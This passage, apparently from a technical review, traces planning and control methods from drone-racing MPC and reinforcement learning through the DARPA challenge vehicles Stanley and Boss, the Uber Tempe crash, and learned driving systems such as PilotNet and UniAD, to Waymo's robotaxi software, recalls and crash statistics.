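Zhao and colleagues ran this missing test with MPPI, which doesn't need slopes. Their controller rewarded progress towards the gates and used no reference path. In simulation, it flew three laps in 7.47 seconds on a circular track and 17.16 seconds on a harder one. A conventional contouring controller took 7.65 and 17.10 seconds. MPC can therefore use the same kind of objective as the policy and still fly fast.

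The real flights, on a small circular track, separate the effects of the objective and the solver more clearly. With MPPI as the solver, changing the objective from contouring to gate progress cut the time from 7.13 to 6.56 seconds, which agrees with Song and colleagues' explanation. But conventional contouring control took only 5.84 seconds. At 50 commands a second, the onboard computer could test only 2,048 candidate plans per cycle, a quarter of the number in simulation. On this hardware, a good solver mattered more than the better objective. Zhao and colleagues did not fly a learned policy, so their results do not show which approach is faster.

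*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. A neural network takes the drone's motion and the positions of the next gates as input and outputs the weights of a quadratic cost, and an MPC solver finds the commands that minimise it. Reinforcement learning trains the network through the solver, with gate progress as the reward, so nobody has to design the cost by hand. In the main version, the solver plans only two steps ahead, because a second network learns to estimate the long-term reward during training.

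In extended tests on a real drone, the hybrid took 5.40 seconds a lap and an ordinary learned policy took 5.39, with almost equal success rates. Both were also tested in a simulated dive through a gust that pushed with 1.5 times the drone's weight, which neither had encountered in training. The hybrid succeeded in 83 per cent of runs, the ordinary policy in 6.5 per cent and a conventional tracking controller in none. The hybrid was also more robust to changes in mass and inertia, even though its solver still used the original values.

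This robustness required much more computation. The hybrid took 13.5 milliseconds to choose a command and 11.5 hours to train, compared with 0.5 milliseconds and 21 minutes for the ordinary policy. *CA-AC-MPC* (Buo, Cammarota and colleagues, 2026) moved the solver to a graphics processor and cut both times markedly while keeping the hybrid's racing performance. It was tested only in simulation.

Researchers still disagree about whether pure reinforcement learning or pure MPC works better. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated method for racing and drifting at the limits of a vehicle's grip. Its evidence includes Swift, a learned policy that beat champion drone pilots using only onboard sensors, but beating people does not show how Swift compares with MPC. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) instead judges that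 contouring controllers, a form of MPC, achieve comparable lap times and perform more consistently over repeated real flights.

The quality of the model may explain much of this disagreement. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) identifies the need for an accurate model as a main weakness of MPC in drone racing, because air flow during violent manoeuvres is hard to predict. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey covering many kinds of machine, found that most researchers reported better results from MPC when they had a known model. Some reported the opposite when the model was poor, but their comparisons did not include robust control.

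## Self-driving cars built from separate modules, 2004 to 2018

The software driving a car in open country or traffic must work out where the car is, what surrounds it and what is about to move before it can compare plans, whereas the racing drones' controllers already had the positions of the gates. Engineers traditionally divided this work among modules, separate programs that each solve one part and send the result to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five typical modules: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers can replace one module without rewriting the others, and they can usually trace a fault to the module that caused it.

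Two desert races tested such systems. In March 2004, the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered $1 million to the first vehicle to drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles raced. The best covered only 7.3 miles, according to Thrun in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*.

According to DARPA's account of the race, the vehicles failed for different reasons. One kept backing away from bushes beside the road until it could go no further. Another got stuck on a rock the size of a football. A third stopped on a steep hill with its engine running because its controller did not apply enough throttle. Sandstorm, the Carnegie Mellon University robot that went furthest, left the track on a mountain bend and got stuck on a bank of earth. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could complete the course,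 so better software might have been enough to finish it.

### Stanley's modules

Stanford University's team took that view when it built Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg. Stanley won the second race in October 2005, finishing in 6 hours 54 minutes. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe about 30 modules that ran in parallel without a central program to coordinate them. Each module worked at its own pace and sent out its latest result with a time stamp. Information flowed in one direction, from sensors to actuators.

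| Module | What it passed on | Times per second |
|---|---|---|
| Laser range-finders | Distances to the ground ahead | 75 |
| Camera | Colour images | About 12 |
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Position and velocity | 10 |
| Motion and wheel sensors | Acceleration, rotation, wheel speed | 100 |
| State estimator | Position, velocity and orientation | 100 |
| Path planner | A path and a speed | 10 |
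| Steering controller | A steering command | 20 |

Stanley's design resembled Gat's three layers without the slow planner at the top. Stanley did not need one because DARPA supplied the route two hours before the race started, as 2,935 points with corridor widths and speed limits.

The state estimator was a Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear motion. While GPS worked, the filter's motion model let the car move in any direction, which allowed for skids. When the signal failed, the model restricted the car to moving in the direction it was pointing, and the filter relied on the wheel sensors. In one test on a paved road, the estimated position was off by only 1.7 metres after 1.3 kilometres without GPS.

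### A probabilistic test for obstacles

Five lasers on Stanley's roof pointed down at the ground ahead, each at a different angle. The mapping module used the car's estimated position and tilt to convert the readings into points in space, then sorted the points into a grid. The simplest rule marks a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points differ in height by more than a limit δ, for example 15 centimetres.

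This rule failed badly because small errors in the estimated tilt produced large errors in height. At 25 metres, a tilt error of half a degree changes a point's estimated height by about 22 centimetres. The rule wrongly labelled 12.6 per cent of the known drivable ground as obstacles, and these false obstacles could force the car off the road.

Thrun and colleagues noticed that the errors grew with the time between two measurements, because the tilt estimate drifted. They therefore modelled the height difference as a normal distribution whose variance increased in proportion to that time. The module marked an obstacle only if

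p(|Zₖ − Zₘ| > δ) > α

where Zₖ and Zₘ are heights measured at times k and m, and α is a threshold.

Suppose two points appear to differ in height by 25 centimetres, δ is 15 centimetres and the error variance grows by 400 square centimetres a second. If the measurements are 0.02 seconds apart, the typical error is 3 centimetres and the probability of a real step higher than δ is over 99.9 per cent. If they are a second apart, the typical error is 20 centimetres and the probability is 71 per cent. With a threshold of 95 per cent, chosen here for illustration, only the first pair counts as an obstacle.

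The team set the real parameters from data. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. A search program then changed one parameter at a time and kept each change that improved the match with these labels. Many of the "obstacle" labels were wrong, because much of the ground beside the track was flat, but they were good enough for tuning. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground mistaken for obstacles fell from 12.6 to 0.002 per cent.

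### Learning the colour of the road while driving

The lasers detected obstacles reliably up to about 22 metres away. At 25 miles an hour, Stanley covered that distance in two seconds, which was enough time to react. The team estimated that winning would require 35 miles an hour, which would cut the time to 1.4 seconds. A camera could see more than 70 metres ahead, but a drivable surface looked different depending on the light, the dust on the lens and the ground itself.

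Stanley used its lasers to train the camera's model during the race. The software selected an area 10 to 20 metres ahead that the laser data showed to be clear, and treated the matching pixels in the camera image as examples of drivable ground. It summarised the colours of these pixels as a few normal distributions and compared them with distributions already in its memory.

If a new colour was close to a stored one, the software averaged the two, weighted by the number of pixels behind each. For example, a stored red value of 120 based on 9,000 pixels would become 122 after 1,000 new pixels with an average of 140. If no stored colour was close, the software stored the new one, replacing the colour with the fewest pixels if the memory was full. It also reduced all the pixel counts after each image, so old examples gradually lost influence. The software then labelled pixels further away as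 drivable if they matched a stored colour and connected to the area that the lasers had cleared.

When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, the model classified the grass ahead as undrivable until it adapted, which took less than a second. The team therefore never used the camera for steering. If the camera module found no clear corridor for 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour, a speed at which the lasers were sufficient. A false alarm from the camera could slow the car but could not make it swerve.

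### Choosing a path and a speed

Suppose a rock lies 20 metres ahead. The mapping module marks it in the grid, and within a tenth of a second the path planner evaluates a set of paths that shift the car left or right by different amounts. Slow shifts, called nudges, keep the car near the centre of the road, while fast ones, called swerves, avoid sudden obstacles. The planner rejects paths that a model of the car shows to be impossible. It scores the rest by adding penalties for hitting obstacles, leaving DARPA's corridor and straying from the middle of the road, then selects the path with the lowest total.

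The steering controller keeps the front wheels on that path with the formula

steering angle = ψ + arctan(kx/u)

where ψ is the angle between the car and the path, x is the sideways distance from the path, u is the speed and k sets the strength of the correction. With k = 1, a car that is parallel to its path but half a metre to one side turns its wheels 2.9 degrees back towards it at 10 metres a second, and 5.7 degrees at 5 metres a second.

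Three modules each recommended a speed, and Stanley used the lowest. The planner based its recommended speed on DARPA's limits, the sharpness of the bends and any swerve in progress. A health monitor lowered its recommended speed after faults, for instance to 10 miles an hour when GPS failed. The third module reacted to slopes and bumps. Tests had shown that the shock from rough ground was approximately proportional to speed, so if a rut at 30 miles an hour produced 1.5 times the permitted shock, the module cut its recommended speed to 20. It then raised that speed gradually as the car covered smooth ground.

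This rule took effect only after Stanley had hit a rut, but ruts often occur close together, so it protected Stanley from the next ones. The team used a person's driving in the mountains to learn the permitted shock and the rate of recovery. During the race, rough or steep ground slowed Stanley on 18 per cent of the course. Thrun and colleagues estimated that, without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm.

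Stanley's worst errors came from a timing fault. The laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time, so some readings received the wrong time stamps. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 3 to 12 metres in that time. The mapping module combined the readings with the wrong car positions and put obstacles on empty ground. The planner found suitable paths around these false obstacles, which made Stanley swerve noticeably four times, once onto a bank beside the road.

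### What traffic added

The desert race had almost no moving obstacles, because officials paused a slow robot before another overtook it. DARPA's Urban Challenge of November 2007 put 11 robots on the streets of a former air base with about 50 cars driven by people. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon University and its partners, won by 19 minutes. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes Boss's modules.

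Imagine that Boss comes up behind a van that has stopped in a two-lane street while a car approaches from the other direction. The decision passes through these steps:

1. **Localisation** finds Boss's place in its lane. A unit that combines GPS, motion and wheel sensors reports a position 100 times a second. Lasers that point at the road detect painted lines, and the software compares them with a map to correct the position. During the final, this correction reached 2.5 metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane.
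2. **Sensor fusion and tracking** combine radar and laser detections into a list of objects. Each entry gives an object's position and speed, and says whether it is moving now and has recently been moving.
3. **Prediction** extends the motion of each moving object. On a road, Boss's software assumes that vehicles follow their lanes, with a separate prediction for each way a driver could go at a junction.
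4. **Route choice** gives the cost of reaching the next checkpoint from every point on the road map, much as Bellman's table does. If the street is blocked, the module adds a penalty that halves after each fixed period, so Boss may eventually return to see whether the road has cleared.
5. **Behaviour choice** selects a manoeuvre, such as waiting behind the van or passing it, and sends the planner a goal and limits on speed and acceleration.
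6. **Trajectory optimisation** generates possible paths to several points across the lane, with a gentle and a sharp version of each, and scores them.
7. **Steering and braking** carry out the path with the best score.

Discrete behaviours were necessary because traffic rules depend on the situation. At a junction where cross traffic had no stop sign, Boss had to wait for a gap long enough to cover the manoeuvre, the delay in its own system and a safety margin. If these take 4, 0.5 and 2 seconds, the gap must be at least 6.5 seconds. Boss also required the gap to stay long enough for a full second, because its tracker sometimes lost a car briefly. A car 80 metres away at 12 metres a second would arrive in 6.7 seconds, but after that second it would be only 5.7 seconds away, so Boss would wait for it. Boss could go ahead of a car 100 metres away at the same speed.

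The engineers also expected the tracker to split one vehicle into several objects or give it a new identity. So at junctions where every driver had to stop, Boss recorded when the front of any vehicle entered a small area at each stop line, instead of following individual cars. It used those times to decide whose turn it was.

### One choice between three trajectories

The costs in this example are invented, but they show how a planner could choose what to do about the stopped van. Suppose that the van leaves just enough room to pass within the lane. The planner gives each trajectory three costs: P for lost progress, C for discomfort and D for poor clearance. It then minimises

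J = w₁P + w₂C + w₃D

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are all 1 to begin with. The prediction module expects the oncoming car to turn off before it reaches the van.

| Trajectory | Progress | Comfort | Clearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Pass close, within the lane | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Pass wide, over the centre line | 2 | 4 | 1 | **7** |

The planner passes wide. If an engineer halves the weight on progress, with the same sensors and street, the totals become 5, 7.5 and 6, so the car waits. Halving the weight on clearance instead makes the totals 9, 5.5 and 6.5, so the car squeezes past the van.

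If the weights are restored and only the prediction changes, so that the oncoming car continues straight on, the clearance cost of passing wide rises from 1 to 12 and that of passing close rises from 5 to 7. The totals are now 9 for waiting, 10 for passing close and 18 for passing wide, so the car waits. If the prediction module wrongly predicts that the oncoming car will turn off, the planner will choose to pass wide at a calculated cost of 7, although the true cost is 18, and a better solver would make the same choice.

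Information can also disappear between modules even when every module is accurate. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the oncoming car will turn off. The expected penalties for waiting, passing close and passing wide are then 9, 8.4 and 9.2, so passing close is best. But if the prediction module sends only the most likely path, the planner passes wide. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of modular driving. Engineers may improve a perception module's detection score without improving the car's plans, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well. This was one reason for training the whole system together.

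### How Boss recovered from errors

Boss made several mistakes of this kind. In a qualifying test, it used a map on which the team had drawn some lanes incorrectly. Boss did not need those lanes to steer, but its prediction module used them and forecast that other cars would enter Boss's lane. There was a wall on the other side, so the planner found too little room, and Boss stopped for about 20 seconds. In the final, the tracker briefly misjudged which way an oncoming vehicle was pointing. Boss swerved to avoid it and ended up very close to a concrete barrier.

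Boss escaped from such situations because its behaviour module handled failure as part of normal operation. If the planner found no path along a lane, the module requested a point 20 metres ahead, then 30 and then 40. If those failed, it tried a point 10 metres behind, so that the sensors could view the obstruction from another angle. After further failures, it tried a U-turn if there was a lane in the opposite direction. The module also treated a goal as failed if the car had not moved at least 10 metres towards it in 90 seconds. As a last resort, if the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, a separate program chose a random point nearby.

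These attempts could be slow or unnecessary. In the final, a programming error kept a vehicle in the planner's list after it had driven away from a stop line. Every new plan failed, and Boss eventually made a U-turn and took a 2.7-kilometre detour. Urmson and colleagues counted three occasions in the four-hour race when Boss might have asked a person for help, and estimated that asking would have saved about 15 minutes.

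### The Tempe crash

Companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads relied on safety drivers, who sat behind the wheel and were supposed to take over when the software failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with one safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

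The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between moving along the next lane and stationary |
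| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. More importantly, whenever an object's classification changed, the prediction module stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed, so the module treated an object newly classified as "other" as stationary. If an object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough for the module to record several positions, the module assumed that it would follow its lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do. Neither assumption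 allowed for someone walking across the road.

The unstable label led to a wrong forecast. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner's input listed Herzberg as a stationary object, and the planner found a valid path around that object. But she was walking, and 0.3 seconds later the path was no longer possible. The tracker had collected several seconds of positions, and even without a label, a straight line through them would probably have shown that she was heading for the car's lane. Boss's tracker, by contrast, did not try to classify vehicles. Boss therefore waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car, but a change of label could not erase its record of an object's motion.

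Another part of the system then delayed the response. Uber's engineers were concerned that false alarms would cause sudden braking, so when the system detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second. During that time it checked the danger and looked for another path, and the safety driver could intervene. After the delay, the system braked hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have cut the speed to roughly 18 miles an hour, if the brakes had reached full force immediately.

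Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The remaining protection was the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone. She spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that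 usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The software's one-second delay depended on an alert driver, but the software sounded no warning until the delay was over.

After the crash, Uber revised the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran a simulation with the recorded sensor data, in which the revised software correctly classified Herzberg when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact.

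## Learned driving and public robotaxi services, 1989 to 2026

Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Learned driving systems replace many such rules with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts to fit examples. Early networks only steered, while later ones also detect objects, predict traffic and choose the path.

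### ALVINN and PilotNet

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range-finder. These fed 29 intermediate units and then 45 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The van steered in the average of the directions represented by the most active unit and its neighbours. ALVINN was a policy in the strict sense, with no map, no model of the van and no search. Pomerleau trained the first version on simulated road images, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

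A later version learned from about five minutes of a person's driving. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image to show the road as it would look from a badly placed van, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back.

Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia repeated the experiment in 2016 with PilotNet, a network of about 250,000 weights. Without any search at run time, it took the image from one front camera and returned 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn, so that driving straight corresponds to zero. They trained it on about 72 hours of driving. Two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right during recording, captured the kind of displaced views that Pomerleau had computed.

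The Nvidia team counted every human intervention as six seconds of manual driving and reported that PilotNet steered 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. That equals one intervention every five minutes.

Neither network had any information about the destination. If half the drivers in the recordings turn left at a junction and half turn right, a network that outputs one number and minimises its squared error learns to go straight on. Guan and colleagues describe the usual remedy, conditional imitation learning, which adds a command such as "turn left" to the input.

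### Why small errors grow in a closed loop

A steering network's mistakes affect the images it receives next, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. A mistake puts the car in a slightly unusual position, and the next image is taken from there. The network was trained on fewer examples from such positions, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar.

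Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in 2010. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is off the road. On the states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability at most ε, so the chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is also at most ε. After that mistake, the car may be in states where the low error rate no longer applies, so it may receive the full penalty at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Summing over the T steps at which the first mistake could occur gives an expected extra penalty of at most εT².

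With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. That is already the largest total loss possible in a 100-step drive, so a learner that agrees with the expert 99 per cent of the time has no useful guarantee. If the car can always recover from a mistake with about one step's worth of loss, the bound is εT, which is 1.

The larger figure is a worst case. A car that makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step and never gets back on the road spends an average of 37 of the 100 steps off it, which is still 37 times as many as a car that recovers at once.

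Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011, called DAgger (dataset aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat.

The error rate ε now refers to states that the learner itself reaches. With enough rounds, the extra cost grows with εT, multiplied by a constant that reflects the cost of recovering from one mistake. In a kart-racing video game, the learned policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, whereas adding only more recordings of the expert hardly helped.

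On a public road, the second step means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes. Researchers have therefore looked for safer sources of the same data. ChauffeurNet, which Guan and colleagues describe, learned from artificially disturbed trajectories, as Pomerleau's van had. Another method, Learning by Cheating, trains a teacher in a simulator that gives it the exact positions of everything. The teacher then trains a student network that receives only camera images, and can supply an action for any state the student reaches.

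A learned controller can also drive in ways that are poorly represented in the data used to fit its model of the car. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a vehicle model to test manoeuvres with abrupt, constant inputs and then trained a controller on it. The controller used smooth, moderate throttle, which the tests had barely covered. For those inputs the model predicted speeds that were too high, partly because the car briefly lost power during gear changes. Wang and colleagues then refitted the model on the controller's own driving, which is DAgger's idea applied to a vehicle model.

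### UniAD and training for the plan

Engineers had little to inspect when PilotNet steered badly. In 2023, a team led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory published UniAD, which restored much of the structure of a modular system but was trained as a whole. UniAD takes a route command and images from six cameras, and returns the car's planned positions for the next three seconds. Separate parts of the network track objects, map the lanes, forecast motion and predict which areas other road users will occupy.

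These parts pass lists of numbers to one another instead of finished decisions such as "this car will turn off". If a plan is poor, training can adjust every part that contributed to it, including the part that detects cars. Guan and colleagues call UniAD a turning point for this reason. They consider a system end-to-end if its parts are trained to support the final plan, however many recognisable parts it has.

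UniAD still runs a small solver in the car. The network proposes a plan τ̂, and the solver looks for a nearby plan τ that minimises

λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ × (closeness of τ to areas that the network expects to be occupied)

The first term keeps the plan near the network's proposal, and the second pushes it away from predicted obstacles. The search can correct a plan that cuts too close to a cyclist, but only if the network has predicted where the cyclist will be.

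### Recorded drives and closed-loop tests

The UniAD team compared the system's plans with recordings of human driving. On average, the planned positions were 1.03 metres from those the human driver later reached, compared with 2.11 metres for an earlier camera-based planner. This kind of test is open-loop, meaning that the plans do not affect what happens next in the recording.

Distance from the human path is a weak measure of driving skill. Stopping a metre short of where the driver stopped gives the same error as stopping a metre too far, though the second may hit the car in front. The measure also rewards plans that just continue the car's current motion. Suppose a recording covers a 30-second wait at a red light, with two images a second. "Keep doing what you are doing" is the right answer for 59 of the 60 images, but a car that follows this rule never starts moving. Hu and colleagues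 cite research showing that the car's current motion largely explains scores on such tests, and that the camera images contribute little.

Bench2Drive, a benchmark from 2024, has the planner drive 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies it by 0.6, for instance, so a car that finishes after one such collision scores 60. The benchmark's creators also measured the same planners against recorded trajectories:

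| Planner | Average distance from recorded path | Driving score | Routes completed without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.8 | 16% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.4 | 15% |
| TCP | 1.96 m | 49.3 | 20% |

TCP, a simpler planner with one front camera, planned paths that were more than twice as far from the recorded path as UniAD's, but it drove better. It still failed on four out of five routes.

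Much of the weakness arose after the network had proposed a path. Hu and colleagues raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 55.9 by adding their solver, without retraining the network. Wang and colleagues report a score of 86.7 for their system, 3.3 points above a widely used leading method. Closed-loop scores have nearly doubled since 2024, but only in simulation, where the other cars follow programmed behaviour.

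### Planners that predict or reason, 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues' system, DIVA, takes camera and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses) and returns throttle, brake and steering commands 20 times a second. It replans at every step, as model predictive control does, but a network produces each plan in one pass, so no solver runs in the car. When the control part reuses the latest results from the cameras and lidar, it needs only 3.8 milliseconds per command. Compared with the leading method, DIVA nearly halved the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and switched the brakes on and off 64 per cent less often.

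World4Drive, from 2025, keeps a limited search. It generates several possible trajectories from camera images, uses a learned world model to predict a compressed version of the scene that would follow each, and selects one. It cannot select a good manoeuvre that the network has not proposed.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, also from 2025, takes video from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It first generates a short text linking the scene to a decision, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is near the kerb, and then generates a trajectory for the next few seconds. Nvidia reported that its plans were up to 12 per cent more accurate in difficult cases than those of a version trained without the text, and that it responded in about a tenth of a second. Generating the text adds computation but does not compare alternative plans against an objective. The trajectory may also fail to match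 the text, even when the text is sensible. Guan and colleagues list connecting language to action and checking a world model's predictions as open problems.

### Waymo's driving system and simulator

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it offered driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

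Waymo's newest cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. Geo News' *Next-gen Waymo robotaxi set for commercial ride-hailing, but first for Waymo employees* reports that this sixth-generation system has 17-megapixel cameras but fewer sensors overall than the fifth generation, which lowers its cost. Lidar can detect things the cameras miss, and the company expects the improved radar to keep working in extreme weather.

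In the software Waymo described in December 2025, a fast network combines readings from all the sensors over time into objects and other features. A slower network, built from Google's Gemini language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. The design differs from both PilotNet, which is a pure policy, and Boss, which is a chain of hand-written modules. Waymo's description omits what the separate layer checks for and how the car chooses among acceptable trajectories.

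Waymo trains large versions of these networks in data centres and uses them to train smaller ones that can run in a car. Much of the practice takes place in simulation. In February 2026 the company announced the Waymo World Model, adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. The Waymo model produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the road and other traffic, the weather or the time of day. Unlike a recording, the generated scene adjusts if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did.

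The simulator can also produce events that a fleet rarely or never meets, such as a tornado or a flooded street, both of which were among Waymo's examples. Three months later, the company recalled its cars because of real floods, so being able to simulate a flood was evidently not enough to ensure the right response to one. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, reports that on faster roads a car might detect water too deep to cross and slow down, but not stop.

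### Waymo's crash record

In late 2025 Waymo claimed that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Potter reports that by November 2026 the company's figures were 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

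Waymo's researchers explained the method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They took human crash rates from police records for the same cities, added an estimate for unreported crashes, and adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Errors in the estimate of unreported crashes are unlikely to explain such a large difference, because serious crashes rarely go unreported.

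The comparison has limits. Waymo's own staff carried it out. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the result does not show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. The comparison covers surface streets, and Waymo began public freeway rides only after the period ended.

Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion about whether robotaxis have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, has made the same objection to claims that the cars save lives.

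The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. Both trends matter to a city because residents experience the total number of accidents, while the rate indicates whether the driving is improving.

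Crash counts also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving vehicles should meet a higher standard than people do.

### What the car updates and what the company updates

A robotaxi constantly revises its estimate of the state while it drives, but the weights of its networks normally stay fixed. Waymo updates the weights by collecting data from the fleet, retraining and testing the networks, and sending the same new software to every car.

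Federal filings show how closely faults follow this cycle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that did not wait properly for school buses. It defines the faulty product as software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. In one case, which Waymo found by monitoring its fleet, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus on 22 September, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out.

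A fleet-wide update can reach thousands of cars within days, but it may not fix the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the earlier recall had been adequate. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

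Another recall concerned the car's estimate of its current situation. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises Waymo's filing about a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into the path of another vehicle. The instruction to stop still applied, so a correct estimate would have kept it while the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had lost information in a similar way when an object's label changed. Waymo corrected the fault with a fleet update that ran from mid-September to 6 November.

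Some research systems also adjust to the individual car while driving. DIVA contains an observer that compares the car's actual response with the response its model predicts and passes an estimate of the difference to the controller. This can compensate for a car that brakes or steers differently from the one used in training, but it does not help the system learn the meaning of objects such as traffic cones.

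### Waymo on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, noted at the time that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds, and that construction and police activity can differ from those on city streets. Freeway construction and police activity both soon caused problems for Waymo.

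NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's chronology of its cars entering construction zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

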